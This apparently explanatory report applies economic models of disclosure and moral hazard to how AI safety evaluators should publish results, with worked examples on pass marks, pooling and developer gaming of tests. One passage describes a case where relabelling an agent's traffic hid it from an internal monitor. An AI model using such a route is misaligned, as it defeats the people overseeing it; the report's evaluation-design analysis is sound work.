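# How much AI safety evaluators should disclose so that developers build safer models

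## The evaluator's choice and why it affects safety

AI safety evaluation tests AI models for harmful or dangerous behaviour, and is often done by an organisation other than the company that built the model. The organisation that runs the test (the evaluator) must decide how much to make public and how much to tell the company (the developer). Suppose an evaluator sends a new chatbot 1,000 hazardous requests and gets unsafe answers to 80 of them, mostly where a request for help with a weapon was framed as role-play. The evaluator could publish nothing, a "pass" (if models pass with under 10 percent unsafe answers), a grade such as B, the exact figure of 8 percent, or a full account of which requests got unsafe answers and why. It can also tell the developer more than it tells anyone else. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study of evaluators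 who work inside AI companies, describes a similar range: no public mention of the review, a statement only that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report. The study assumes that the developer's staff receive the full findings privately in every case.

The evaluator's choice of what to publish affects safety because the developer can learn the disclosure rules before it builds. If the public will see only "pass" for any failure rate of 10 percent or less, a developer whose model is at 8 percent has no commercial reason to reduce it to 4. Publishing the exact figure gives the developer that reason, but also a reason to train the model on requests that resemble the evaluator's, which lowers the figure and may leave the model as dangerous as before.

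### The order of moves

Economists have models of this situation, though they wrote them for schools, rating agencies and online marketplaces, and applying them to AI is an inference. Boleslavsky and Kim (2018), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Moral Hazard*, set out a game between a sender, an agent and a receiver, whose roles match those of the evaluator, the developer and the audience. The audience here means everyone who rewards or punishes the developer on what the evaluator discloses: customers, investors, insurers, regulators, the press. Saeedi and Shourideh (2020), in *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, use a similar game, call the audience "the market", and let the agent spend effort on looking good. In AI terms the moves come in this order:

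1. The evaluator announces a disclosure policy, a rule that fixes what it will reveal, and to whom, for each possible test result.
2. The developer, knowing the policy, splits its budget between safety effort, which is costly work that makes the model safer in use, and gaming, which raises the test result without making the model safer. Economists also call gaming window dressing.
3. The evaluator runs the test and sees a result, which measures safety with some error.
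4. The evaluator discloses what the policy prescribes.
5. The audience revises its belief about the model's safety and rewards the developer accordingly, by buying, investing, insuring or approving.

Disclosure policies differ mainly in how much they pool results, meaning how many different results share one public label. A coarse grade covers a range of scores, and pass/fail is the coarsest. An evaluator can also combine pooling with exact disclosure. Under lower censorship, it pools all results below a threshold and reveals exact results above it; upper censorship does the reverse.

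Boleslavsky and Kim's game simplifies by assuming that the agent cares only about the outside reward, which is probably too harsh a description of some AI developers. Both games also end after a single test, whereas a real developer can refuse to take part, or can resubmit the same model or a changed one after an unwelcome result.

### Hidden effort and the audience's belief

A developer may announce a large safety programme, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the money went into making the model safer or improving its test result. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party's reward depends on effort that others do not observe. In Saeedi and Shourideh's version, the market pays according to the disclosed result and its own guess about effort. If a developer secretly cuts its safety work, that guess stays the same and only the odds of a bad result change. The developer's incentive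 to do safety work therefore depends entirely on the test and on what the evaluator discloses about it.

Information design is the study of how to choose what other people learn in order to change what they do. In its literal form, as Bergemann and Morris describe it, a designer can commit to whichever arrangement of information suits her best. Much of this work starts from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009), which gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to run and must report its full outcome to a judge. The judge initially thinks the defendant is 30 percent likely to be guilty, and convicts if that probability reaches 50 percent. If the investigation always finds the truth, the judge convicts 30 percent of the time. If it makes all guilty defendants and three in seven innocent ones look guilty, the judge convicts 60 percent of the time, even though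 he knows how the prosecutor designed it.

Boleslavsky and Kim kept these numbers, replaced the prosecutor with a school that grades students, and let the student decide whether to work. Their example carries over to AI with a change of names. Say that a developer which does the safety work ends up with a safe model three times in ten, and a developer which skips it never does. The work costs 0.2, on a scale where adoption by customers is worth 1. Customers adopt a model if they think it at least 50 percent likely to be safe. The evaluator passes every safe model and also a share *q* of the unsafe ones. Bayesian updating, the rule by which a rational audience revises a belief in the light of evidence, then gives:

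P(safe | pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

At *q* = 3/7, the belief after a pass is exactly 0.5, just enough for adoption, but this assumes that the developer did the work. A developer that does the work wins adoption with probability 0.6, which leaves 0.4 after the cost. A developer that skips it wins adoption whenever its unsafe model passes, which happens with probability 0.43, and has no cost to subtract, so skipping is the better choice. Customers can work this out too, so they stop trusting the pass and adopt no one's model. In general, the work raises the chance of adoption by 0.3(1 − *q*), which covers its cost only if *q* is at most one third.

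| Share of unsafe models that pass | Belief after a pass, if the developer worked | Gain in adoption from the work | Does the work repay its cost of 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.20 | Just |
| 3/7 | 0.50 | 0.17 | No |

So a label can be informative enough for buyers, supposing the work took place, and still too lenient to make the work take place.

Bayes' rule also limits what any policy can do. Kamenica and Gentzkow build their analysis on the fact that updated beliefs, weighted by how often each arises, must average out to the audience's starting belief. At *q* = 1/3, a model passes with probability 8/15, and customers' belief is then 9/16. If it doesn't pass, their belief is 0. The average is 0.3, which is where they began. For a given level of effort, then, an evaluator can choose which results raise or lower the audience's opinion of a developer,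 but it cannot improve the average opinion.

In one of Boleslavsky and Kim's examples, letting the audience see the effort itself led to less effort and less informative signals. The sender in their game has its own preferences about what the receiver does, so the finding may not hold for an evaluator that wants only safety. It is still evidence against assuming that more openness always produces more effort.

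### Keeping to the policy

The calculation depends on commitment, the evaluator's ability to keep to its announced policy after it has seen the results. The developer has already spent its money by the time the evaluator fails two in three unsafe models, so no verdict can change that spending. At that point, a school that wants its students hired would rather pass them all. An AI evaluator may want to soften a verdict on a company whose cooperation it needs next year, or to publish more than it promised because the result alarms it. A developer that expects either will plan for that instead of the announced policy.

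Kamenica and Gentzkow think commitment is plausible for a school or a rating agency with coarse grades, which will inevitably learn everything but can bind itself to a rule about what it reveals. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender that can withhold an unwelcome outcome, and finds that the audience's suspicion can sometimes substitute for commitment. For that to work, the audience must respond to silence in the way the sender likes least. The equivalent in AI would be a public that treats a missing score as a bad one.

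Kamenica and Lin add that a school which benefits from committing to a grading policy must prefer to grade unfairly, meaning that equally able students can receive different grades. Passing one unsafe model in three is unfair in this sense. But the students in their model do not choose how hard to work. When a developer chooses its effort before the test, a promise is useful even for a simple pass threshold, because the developer relies on it when setting its budget. Some evaluators now make partial promises in public. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, set out what the organisation planned to assess and what it expected to publish.

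### Informing, screening and motivating

An evaluator can have three aims in disclosing results, and they lead to different policies. The first is to inform its audience about a model that already exists. For example, an insurer setting a premium for the chatbot with 80 unsafe answers would want the exact figure and the role-play pattern. Extra information cannot leave a rational decision-maker worse off in a single decision about a finished model, so an evaluator with this aim should publish everything that is safe to publish.

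The evaluator may instead want to screen out unsafe models. A regulator deciding whether to allow or refuse a release only needs to know whether the model meets the threshold for approval. This follows from a general result in Kamenica and Gentzkow that a sender loses nothing by limiting its messages to one recommendation for each action the receiver might take. The regulator has two possible actions, so a pass/fail result is enough.

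Motivating safety effort differs from screening because it concerns models that developers have not built yet. A developer deciding whether to spend more on safety responds to the gap between the reward for a safer result and the reward for a less safe one. A pass/fail test can screen perfectly and still give a developer comfortably above the threshold no reason to go further. Conversely, an evaluator might do well to hide differences that the audience would like to see, if hiding them increases the reward for effort. Saeedi and Shourideh assume screening away, so any pooling in their best ratings serves to motivate the agent. Motivation is also the natural aim for an evaluator with no money to hand out. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2024) studies certifiers that cannot pay for quality and can only use ratings. It takes full disclosure as the benchmark because the market then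 sees and rewards every extra bit of investment. The rest of this report focuses on motivation.

### Why fully visible safety may still fall short

Even if the test were perfect and everyone saw the exact result, developers could still spend too little on safety, because much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who are neither customers nor investors. For example, suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $24 million in expected losses, of which $4 million would fall on customers and $20 million on third parties. The safeguard is well worth building, but customers will pay at most $4 million extra for it, so the developer has no commercial reason to build it.

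*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows that a shortfall in safety investment can arise even among companies that do business with one another. In the model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer chatbot. When the chatbot misbehaves, the firms lose reputation or pay penalties, but the provider suffers no direct loss. The provider first decides how much safety data to train on. The firms then bargain with it over access fees, add their own safety training and compete for customers. The provider benefits from safety indirectly, because a safer model saves the firms money and the provider receives part of that saving through a higher fee.

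When subscription fees are flat and the firms still do some safety training themselves, the provider invests only a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the amount that would maximise the industry's joint profit. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ is how well its safety data transfers to the firms' tasks. If both are one half, the provider trains on about a quarter of the ideal amount of data. Competition, by contrast, drives the firms to invest more than would maximise joint profit. They also top up whatever the provider supplies to reach a target level, so extra work by the provider displaces some of theirs but never lowers the total.

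That target rises with the penalty for accidents, but less than proportionally. Tsoy's formula is (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where *b* is the safety penalty, *A* is the sensitivity of a firm's profit to its costs, λ is the price of safety data and β is the speed at which accidents fall as data grows. With β = 1, doubling the penalty raises the target by about 41 percent. If published test results led customers to punish unsafe models more heavily, the effect would presumably resemble a rise in *b*. This is an inference, because the model does not include a disclosure policy. Tsoy assumes that regulators audit perfectly and that the audit does not distort what companies invest in, but a real evaluator cannot take either for granted. The model also covers only lower-impact errors that more data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risks. The shortfall is probably larger for those risks, because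 the victims would mostly be people outside the transaction.

In Tsoy's model, enforced minimum standards raise investment, but strict ones may drive the provider out of the market. An evaluator with no power to fine, subsidise or forbid must treat its audience's willingness to reward safety as roughly fixed, and choose its disclosures so that the reward goes to safety effort and as little as possible to gaming.

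### The result, the test and the diagnosis

An evaluator can withhold the result, the content of the test or the diagnosis, and these choices are largely independent. The audience rewards developers based on the result (a score, a grade or a pass), so how finely the evaluator reports it determines how much incentive the developer has to improve.

Developers can game a test more easily if they know its content. In a private test, the evaluator withholds the items so that developers cannot simply train on them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the general safety benchmark run by MLCommons, an engineering consortium. It has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided between a public practice set and a private official set, and its grades are published. MLCommons also has a jailbreak benchmark, which measures how well models resist prompts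 crafted to get around their safeguards. It keeps this set of attacks secret to stop developers from fitting their models to the test and to keep working attacks out of circulation. Such secrecy can weaken through leakage, which is what developers learn about a private test from its published results over repeated rounds.

A diagnostic report describes which tests a model failed and how. Charnock and colleagues give an example from 2026, when METR, a nonprofit evaluator, worked inside the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents covered only traffic labelled as coming from one product, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitor. An engineer can act on that description, but a C for monitoring would not have shown where to look. Publishing the description immediately would also have told readers how to evade the monitor.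 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this danger, along with commercial sensitivity, as a reason for showing evaluators more than the public. Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

Private diagnosis also carries a risk, because a developer that learns which 80 requests got through could train the model to refuse those requests instead of repairing the weakness behind them.

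## Models of grading when developers can only improve safety

Suppose a developer can raise its test result only by making its model safer, not by gaming the test. Publishing the exact result might still motivate the developer less than hiding part of it, because economists have found conditions under which partial disclosure makes an agent work harder.

Those conditions depend on how much control the agent has. In some models the agent decides exactly how good its product will be, and agents differ in how easily they can achieve quality. In others the agent decides only how hard to work, and luck affects the result. *Inducing Effort Through Grades* (Rodina and Farragut, 2020) analyses both cases, while most other studies choose one. The choice matters for AI evaluators because a pass/fail test can be the best policy when the agent controls quality exactly but a poor one when luck plays a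 part.

### When the developer controls safety exactly

In *Optimal Quality Certification*, Zapechelnyuk (2020) studied how certification can push producers to supply better products. He found that simple systems, such as pass/fail rules and quality assurance, are optimal under standard assumptions. Quality assurance keeps products below a minimum quality off the market and reveals the quality of the rest, so it works like lower censorship. Xiao generalised the result in the September 2026 version of *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, which also allows the rating to be partly random.

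In AI terms, Xiao's model works as follows. Each developer has an ability θ, which it knows and the evaluator does not. It chooses a level of safety *q* at a cost of *c*(*q*)/θ, so safety is cheaper for abler developers. The audience sees the evaluator's label and pays *w*, its best estimate of *q*. Multiplying the developer's profit by θ does not change which choice is best, and gives the payoff

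θ*w* − *c*(*q*)

Under full disclosure, the developer's reward from the audience is exactly *q*, so it adds safety until the marginal cost *c*′(*q*) equals its ability θ. For example, suppose *c*(*q*) = *q*²/2 and ability is spread evenly between 1 and 2. Each developer then chooses *q* = θ, and average safety is 1.5.

Now suppose the evaluator announces only whether a model reaches a safety level of 2. Developers then gain nothing from safety work that goes beyond 2 or falls short of it. The audience knows this, so it pays 2 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Passing is worth 2θ − 2 to the developer, which is zero or more for everyone with an ability of at least 1. All developers therefore build to 2, and average safety rises from 1.5 to 2.

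The test achieves this by removing the option that most developers would have preferred. Under full disclosure, the least able developer builds a model with safety 1, gets credit for it and has a payoff of 0.5. Under the pass/fail test, a model with safety 1 gets the same label as a model with safety 0, so the developer must choose between 2 and 0. It chooses 2, which leaves it with a payoff of 0. Zapechelnyuk treats certification as a delegation problem for this reason. The evaluator in effect gives developers a list of safety levels to choose from, and can leave out the ones they would prefer.

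Even with pooling, the audience here can work out the safety of every model from its label, because nobody builds a model that only just fails or one that passes with room to spare. Xiao adds that an evaluator concerned only with quality has no reason to break its promise after the test, because quality is already fixed by then. Commitment is therefore less of a problem for it than for a school that wants its students hired.

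The size of the gain depends on the pass mark:

| Policy | Share of developers that pass | Safety of the models that pass | Average safety, all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | No pass mark | 1 to 2 | 1.50 |
| Pass mark of 1.5 | 100% | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| Pass mark of 2 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| Pass mark of 2.5 | 75% | 2.5 | 1.88 |
| Pass mark of 3 | 50% | 3 | 1.50 |
| Pass mark of 3.5 | 25% | 3.5 | 0.88 |

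A pass mark of 1.5 is no better than exact scores, because it raises the weaker half of developers to 1.5 but lets the abler half drop to the same level. Lower censorship, in which the evaluator publishes exact scores only above 1.5, would avoid that loss. The abler developers would then raise safety to the level they prefer, and average safety would be about 1.63.

### How the spread of ability changes the best policy

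Whether to hide results, and which ones, depends on how many developers are strong and how many are weak. Suppose an evaluator that publishes exact scores starts reporting every score within a narrow band as the bottom of that band. Among developers who would have scored inside the band, the weaker ones now do only enough safety work to reach the bottom, while the abler ones do more so that they reach the top and avoid the shared label. Xiao shows that these two effects are equally large if each ability is equally common. The change therefore improves safety overall when abler developers outnumber weaker ones in that range, and reduces it when weaker ones are more numerous.

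If higher levels of ability are more common than lower ones, this reasoning applies across the whole range and a pass/fail test is optimal. The pass mark should then be higher than the safety level even the most able developer would reach under full disclosure. For example, suppose ability ranges from nearly 0 to 1, and an ability of 0.8 is twice as common as one of 0.4. By Xiao's formula, the best pass mark is about 1.15. A third of developers fail and do no safety work, but average safety is 0.77, compared with 0.67 when the evaluator discloses exact scores.

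If strong developers are rarer than weak ones, the evaluator should set a minimum that even the least able developer will choose to meet, because a higher one would lose too many weak developers. It should publish exact scores above that minimum, a policy called lower censorship. When most developers have middling ability, with fewer at either extreme, lower censorship is again the best policy that involves no randomness, with a minimum that developers of the most common ability just meet.

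In the example with abilities from 1 to 2, pass/fail does as well as lower censorship only because no developer wants to go beyond a mark of 2. If abilities were spread evenly from 1 to 4, a pass mark of 2 would hold every developer to 2, while exact scores would give an average safety level of 2.5. Lower censorship with a minimum of 2 would raise the average to 2.67. A pass/fail test with a mark of 4 would also give 2.67, but a third of developers would do no safety work. The gap in ability between large and small AI companies is probably wide, which favours publishing exact scores above the minimum.

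An evaluator could also randomise what it discloses. Rodina and Farragut found that random grades can sometimes lead developers to invest more than predictable ones do, and Xiao works out when. In Xiao's scheme, every developer below the minimum fails. For the rest, the evaluator publishes the full assessment with some probability and otherwise announces only a pass. A developer that barely meets the minimum benefits from the chance that the audience will mistake it for a better one, so the evaluator can raise the minimum without making that developer give up on meeting it.

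The probability of publication is lowest for middling results. A developer near the minimum can therefore improve to make publication less likely and be grouped with better developers, while one near the top can improve to make publication more likely. Those in between have less reason to work, so the scheme helps only if they are scarce. For many common distributions of ability, it has no benefit. In Xiao's main example, it raises average quality by 0.37 percent. In a more extreme example, where about two thirds of agents are close to the lowest ability and the rest are spread evenly, it raises average quality by 10.69 percent. An AI evaluator would have to explain to the public why it released one company's assessment and withheld another's, which seems hard to justify for a gain of that size.

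### A bar set too high

When developers' abilities range from 1 to 2, a pass mark of 3 and exact scores both produce an average safety level of 1.5. The least safe model has a safety level of 1 under exact scores, but with the pass mark half the models reach 3 and the other half get no safety work. If a regulator keeps failed models off the market, there are fewer suppliers, but if those models stay on sale, the public is exposed to the most dangerous models the developers could have built. An evaluator that worries mainly about the worst models should therefore choose a lower pass mark than the one that maximises average safety.

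At a mark half a point too high (2.5), a quarter of developers give up, but the average can hide this problem. The average is 1.88 at that mark and only 1.50 at a mark half a point too low, so erring on the strict side looks better. Xiao's results also suggest caution about strict marks, because the best minimum falls as the evaluator counts more of what safety costs the developers. An evaluator that counted all of that cost would publish exact scores.

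The pass mark at which developers start to give up also depends on how much the audience will pay for safety. Suppose developers receive half of the value of safety instead of all of it, much as the provider in Tsoy's model receives only part. The highest mark that every developer will meet then falls from 2 to 1. If the evaluator keeps the mark at 2, only a developer with the maximum ability will find passing worthwhile, and the rest will stop trying. An evaluator that overestimates public demand for safety could therefore do worse with a demanding standard than with no standard.

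*Delegation Rights* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where AI agents need certification and the standard caps the risk remaining after safety investment. A lenient cap reduces risk little, and a strict one requires so much investment that compliance may not be worthwhile. Certification does better than both alternative regimes in the model only for caps between 0.022 and 0.047, about 17 percent of the range studied. These figures suggest that the useful range for a standard can be narrow, but they come from one set of assumed parameters, and the study does not present the pattern as a general law.

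Part of the difficulty is that a single mark treats a weak developer that tried hard the same as one that did nothing. Camboni and Carnehl, who study tests that can measure investment as well as results, propose a pass/fail test that an agent can pass either by meeting a high bar for results or by meeting a lower bar and investing a required amount. Testing investment alone would be fragile because it guarantees nothing about the outcome. If the audience expects no one to invest, passing brings little benefit, so no one invests. An AI evaluator that works inside a company might be able to check investment, for instance by looking at how much adversarial testing a model went through, but one that only sends requests to the finished model cannot.

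Sometimes the best remedy is to lower the threshold. Hui, who has studied eBay's move to a stricter threshold for its seller badge, says in a summary by the American Economic Association that a ride-hailing platform may gain by lowering its requirement for drivers, because passengers need an adequate driver more than a superb one. The same could hold for AI if a few very careless developers cause most of the danger.

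### When luck affects the result

A developer that works hard on safety may still release a model with a serious flaw, and a careless one may avoid such flaws by luck. Saeedi and Shourideh model this in the August 2026 version of their paper, where the agent (here, the developer) has no private ability and its effort changes only the odds of each result.

Under full disclosure, a developer earns what its result is worth to the market. If the evaluator pools several results, the developer earns their average value for any of them, weighted by how often each occurs when the developer makes the expected effort. A developer that makes the expected effort therefore earns the same on average whatever the evaluator hides. But the rating can change how much a developer earns if it secretly does less.

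Suppose a model can be worth 0, 1 or 2 to the audience. Without safety effort, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. With effort, they are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The audience expects the developer to make the effort.

- If the evaluator publishes exact results, a developer that makes the effort earns 1.10 on average and one that does not earns 1.00. The reward for effort is 0.10.
- If it pools the top two results, both earn (0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2)/0.9, or about 1.22. A developer that makes the effort still earns 1.10, but one that does not earns 0.86, so the reward is 0.24.
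- If it pools the bottom two results, both earn 0.875. Effort again brings in 1.10, but a developer that makes no effort now earns 1.21. The reward is −0.11, so effort loses money even if it costs nothing.

If effort lowers the developer's payoff by 0.15, the developer will make it only when the evaluator pools the top two results. The best result is more likely without effort (0.3) than with it (0.2), so a bonus for that result mostly goes to developers that skipped the effort. Pooling removes the bonus and leaves a large gap between the reward for the worst result, which effort prevents, and the reward for any other.

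The same rating would be harmful if effort had a different effect. If the probabilities without effort stay the same but effort changes them to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, effort now makes the best result more likely. The reward for effort is then 0.40 when the evaluator discloses exact results and 0.31 when it pools the top two. The table also includes an example in which effort makes both extremes more likely.

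| What effort does | Probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 without effort | With effort | Reward under exact results | Reward with top two pooled | Reward with bottom two pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows both tails | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| Shifts results up | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Widens both tails | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.40 |

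Saeedi and Shourideh prove a general version of this pattern. The best rating depends on how much more likely each result is with effort than without. If that ratio keeps rising from the worst result to the best, as in their example of routine tasks, no rating produces more effort than full disclosure. When effort makes both very good and very bad results less likely, as in maintenance work, the ratio rises and then falls, and upper censorship maximises effort. When effort makes both extremes more likely, as in research and development, the ratio falls and then rises, and lower censorship is best. A researcher who tries something ambitious is more likely to fail badly, so punishing bad failures in full would discourage ambition.

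They connect these results to real platforms. The delivery services Shipt and Instacart forgive some low ratings, which resembles lower censorship, and ratings on Airbnb cluster near the top, which resembles upper censorship. These comparisons are interpretations after the fact. Airbnb's ratings could be high for many reasons unrelated to motivating hosts.

In their main numerical example, effort widens both tails of the distribution of results. Results are normally distributed with mean *a* and standard deviation *ka*, where *a* is effort, and the cost of effort is *a*²/2. Under full disclosure, the agent chooses an effort of 1. With *k* = 1, pooling about the lowest 56 percent of results maximises effort, raising it to roughly 1.22. The evaluator should hide more when effort spreads out the results more strongly, and at *k* = 4 the best share to pool is 75 percent. Pooling nearly all results,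 however, drives effort to zero.

In this example, more effort raises the standard deviation of results along with the mean, so it does not clearly improve safety. At *k* = 1, about 16 percent of results fall below zero at any level of effort, and more effort pushes those failures further below zero. An evaluator concerned about catastrophes would be accepting worse disasters in exchange for better typical models, and would also be hiding how bad the disasters were.

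### Errors in the test and comparisons between developers

A model's grade can depend on luck in the test as well as luck in how the model turns out. *School-Based Statistical Discrimination* (Bizzotto and Vigier, 2022) studies schools whose pass/fail grades sometimes misclassify students. It finds that a tough rule, which never passes a bad student but fails some good ones, gives the strongest incentive to students whom employers think weak. A lenient rule, which never fails a good student but passes some bad ones, works better for students whom employers think strong.

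Suppose an AI evaluator can use either of two grading rules, each of which makes a safe model 50 percentage points more likely to pass than an unsafe one. The tough rule passes half of the safe models and no unsafe ones, while the lenient rule passes every safe model and half of the unsafe ones. If the audience thinks a developer is only 20 percent likely to produce a safe model, turning an unsafe model into a safe one raises the developer's expected pay by 0.44 under the tough rule and 0.17 under the lenient one. If the audience thinks the developer is 80 percent likely to succeed, the gains are 0.17 under the tough rule and 0.44 under the lenient one. The tough rule gives a doubted newcomer more to gain because a pass proves that its model is safe. A trusted company has more to lose under the lenient rule, where a fail proves that its model is unsafe.

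An evaluator that followed this advice would give the benefit of the doubt to the companies with the best reputations. That would look unfair, and it would let through unsafe models from the developers whose products the public trusts most readily. Here, motivating developers conflicts directly with screening out dangerous models.

Evaluators usually test several companies' models and publish the results side by side, which can change developers' incentives again. Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, studies workers who want the market to think they are talented. In this model, a worker's incentive to work hard is the covariance between their pay and the evidence of effort in the results, so it is stronger when the market pays more after results that effort makes more likely. With a single worker, full disclosure is optimal even though output is noisy. Rodina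 (2020), in *Information Design and Career Concerns*, finds that whether more precise information strengthens incentives depends largely on how effort changes what performance reveals about ability.

When workers' talents are related, one worker's good result raises the market's opinion of everyone's talent, but it also makes colleagues' good results look less like the product of effort. Workers can therefore free-ride on one another's reputations. If each worker's market sees only that worker's rating, the principal does better with a rating that adjusts for colleagues' results than with one that reveals all of them. If every market sees every rating, as with a public leaderboard, full disclosure is still optimal as long as the workers find effort about equally hard. When some find it much harder than others, hiding some information can shift effort towards those who find it easier. AI companies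 draw on the same published research and hire from the same pool of people, so their results are probably related in this way. But the market in Yildirim's model pays for talent, so the result applies more to a company's reputation for future AI models than to sales of its current one.

A leaderboard may also lead the audience to care about rank instead of safety. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, found that students who care mainly about their position in the class often work harder for letter grades than for exact marks, even when scores are partly random. If one developer reliably scores 20 points more than another, neither can change their order by working harder when exact scores are published, but with broad grades the leader can fall into its rival's grade if it relaxes, and the rival can reach the leader's grade if it works harder. This argument for coarse grades applies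 only where customers reward being first, which an insurer that sets premiums by expected losses would not do.

### Why the two approaches disagree about pass/fail

The disagreement is clearest for a single developer with an ability of 1 and a cost of *q*²/2. If the developer controls safety exactly, exact scores lead it to choose 1, and a pass mark of 2 leads it to choose 2. If luck also moves the model's safety up or down by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1, exact scores still lead the developer to aim for 1. But the best pass mark, which it meets half the time, leads it to aim for only about 0.64.

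One reason is how the audience interprets a fail. Under exact control, no model fails by accident, so the audience can assume that the developer of a failed model did no safety work, and the developer will do a great deal to avoid that judgement. When luck affects the result, the audience expects that the developer did the work and attributes a fail to bad luck. In the example, a pass earns about 1.6 more than a fail, and a little extra effort only slightly changes the odds of passing.

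Luck also puts some models in the ranges that the evaluator hides. Developers with exact control over safety avoid those ranges, so hiding them conceals no actual results. With luck, models can fail or pass by different margins, but a pass/fail label gives all failing models one price and all passing models another. The developer therefore loses the reward for moving a model from a bad fail to a narrow one, or from a narrow pass to a comfortable one. Xiao notes that the argument for simple ratings no longer holds once the quality that results from investment depends on chance, and Saeedi and Shourideh note that their result on simple thresholds can fail when effort determines results exactly.

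Pass/fail grades can still beat exact scores when luck affects results. In the example where effort makes both the best and worst results less likely, a pass/fail test with a low pass mark groups the top two of three results together, which more than doubles the reward for effort. With more than three possible results, upper censorship would reward effort even more, because it would also show how badly each failing model did.

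### Which description fits safety work

None of these studies measured work on AI safety, so any answer is an inference. Developers can control some safety results almost exactly. A developer that wants its chatbot to refuse hazardous requests can write thousands of them, test each version of the model and keep training until the failure rate reaches its target. The evaluator's measurement adds little random error. If the true failure rate is 8 percent, a test with 1,000 requests will usually give a result between 6.3 and 9.7 percent. For known hazards like these, there is good theoretical support for setting a minimum standard that nearly all developers can meet and reporting exact scores above it.

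Luck matters more for hazards that the developer has not thought of. Whether a new type of jailbreak works on a model may depend on details of training that nobody chose with that attack in mind. Developers guard against such surprises largely by adding safeguards and monitoring, so that a single flaw does less damage. Saeedi and Shourideh recommend upper censorship for maintenance work, which this resembles, but only when effort makes the best results rarer as well as the worst, and it is hard to see why careful safety work would do that. If it prevents disasters without making excellent results less likely, the best policy is to publish exact results. An evaluator could look for evidence by checking whether top scores are less common among models that received more safety work.

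Research on new safety methods could make both very safe and very unsafe models more likely, since an untested training technique may work very well or fail unexpectedly. Taken literally, the theory implies that an evaluator should hide the worst results to encourage such research. That would be dangerous for an AI evaluator to do, because the audience most needs warnings about the models with those results. A developer can also test a risky technique internally without releasing the model, so it needs less protection from bad public results than a seller whose every delivery is rated.

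An evaluator often will not know which kind of effort a developer can make. In the three examples above, pooling the top results makes effort unprofitable when effort widens the tails, and pooling the bottom results does so when effort narrows them. Disclosing exact results rewards effort in all three. The same holds whenever luck affects the result and the audience rewards the developer according to the result it sees, because the reward under full disclosure then equals the average improvement from effort. Full disclosure may produce less effort than the ideal rating, but it therefore never penalises work that makes models safer on average, as a badly chosen coarse rating can.

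## Models in which developers can also game the test

Publishing exact results never penalises work that makes models safer on average, but it also rewards gaming that raises the average result. An evaluator can respond by changing how it reports results or by changing what the test measures and how hard the test is to pass.

### Why a rewarded measure attracts gaming

Much of the theory builds on a 1991 paper by Holmström and Milgrom about employees who divide their effort among several tasks. If an employer ties pay to a measure of performance, employees do whatever raises that measure with the least effort, whether or not the employer values it.

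Suppose a developer's score is *a* + *g*, where *a* is its safety effort and *g* is its gaming. Safety effort costs the developer *a*²/2, and gaming costs it *g*²/6. If each point earns the developer *r*, it increases each activity until one more point would cost *r*. It therefore chooses *a* = *r* and *g* = 3*r*, so three quarters of its score comes from gaming. Halving *r* would halve the gaming but also the safety effort.

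A rational audience expects 3*r* points of gaming and subtracts them from the score. The developer still games the test, because the audience will subtract those points either way. The gaming therefore costs the developer money without improving its reputation. It can also make models less safe if it takes up staff and computing power that would otherwise go to safety work.

An employer can respond to gaming by tying less pay to the measure. An AI evaluator has less control over the reward because the audience decides what a result is worth. But Saeedi and Shourideh point out that a rating can remove the reward for better results over part of the range, and they argue that it should do so where results mainly reflect manipulation.

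### Pooling the results that gaming improves

In the earlier example, the developer's results are worth 0, 1 or 2 to the audience, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 if the developer makes no safety effort. In this version, the developer can also change its test results without changing how safe its model is. The audience expects effort and no gaming, so it pays the same for each label as before.

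Gaming could turn adequate results into excellent ones, for instance if the developer trains its model on the hardest questions in a public benchmark. Or it could turn failures into adequate results, for instance if the developer blocks the few phrases that produce the most obvious failures. The table shows what each activity adds to the developer's expected earnings, before costs.

| What the developer does | Probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 | Reward under exact results | Reward with top two pooled | Reward with bottom two pooled |
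|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety effort | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| Gaming that inflates adequate results | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Gaming that hides failures | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0 |

Publishing exact results rewards each kind of gaming twice as much as safety effort. If effort costs 0.15 and inflating adequate results costs 0.05, a developer will game the test when the evaluator publishes exact results. Pooling the top two results makes this gaming worthless because it only moves results within the pooled range, so the developer does the safety work instead.

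Pooling the top two results does not deter gaming that hides failures. Safety effort earns its reward under this label by preventing failures, so gaming that appears to prevent just as many earns the same 0.24. Pooling the bottom two results would remove that reward, but it would also make safety effort unprofitable. No grouping of the three results rewards safety effort without also rewarding this gaming, so the evaluator would have to make gaming harder, perhaps by withholding the test items.

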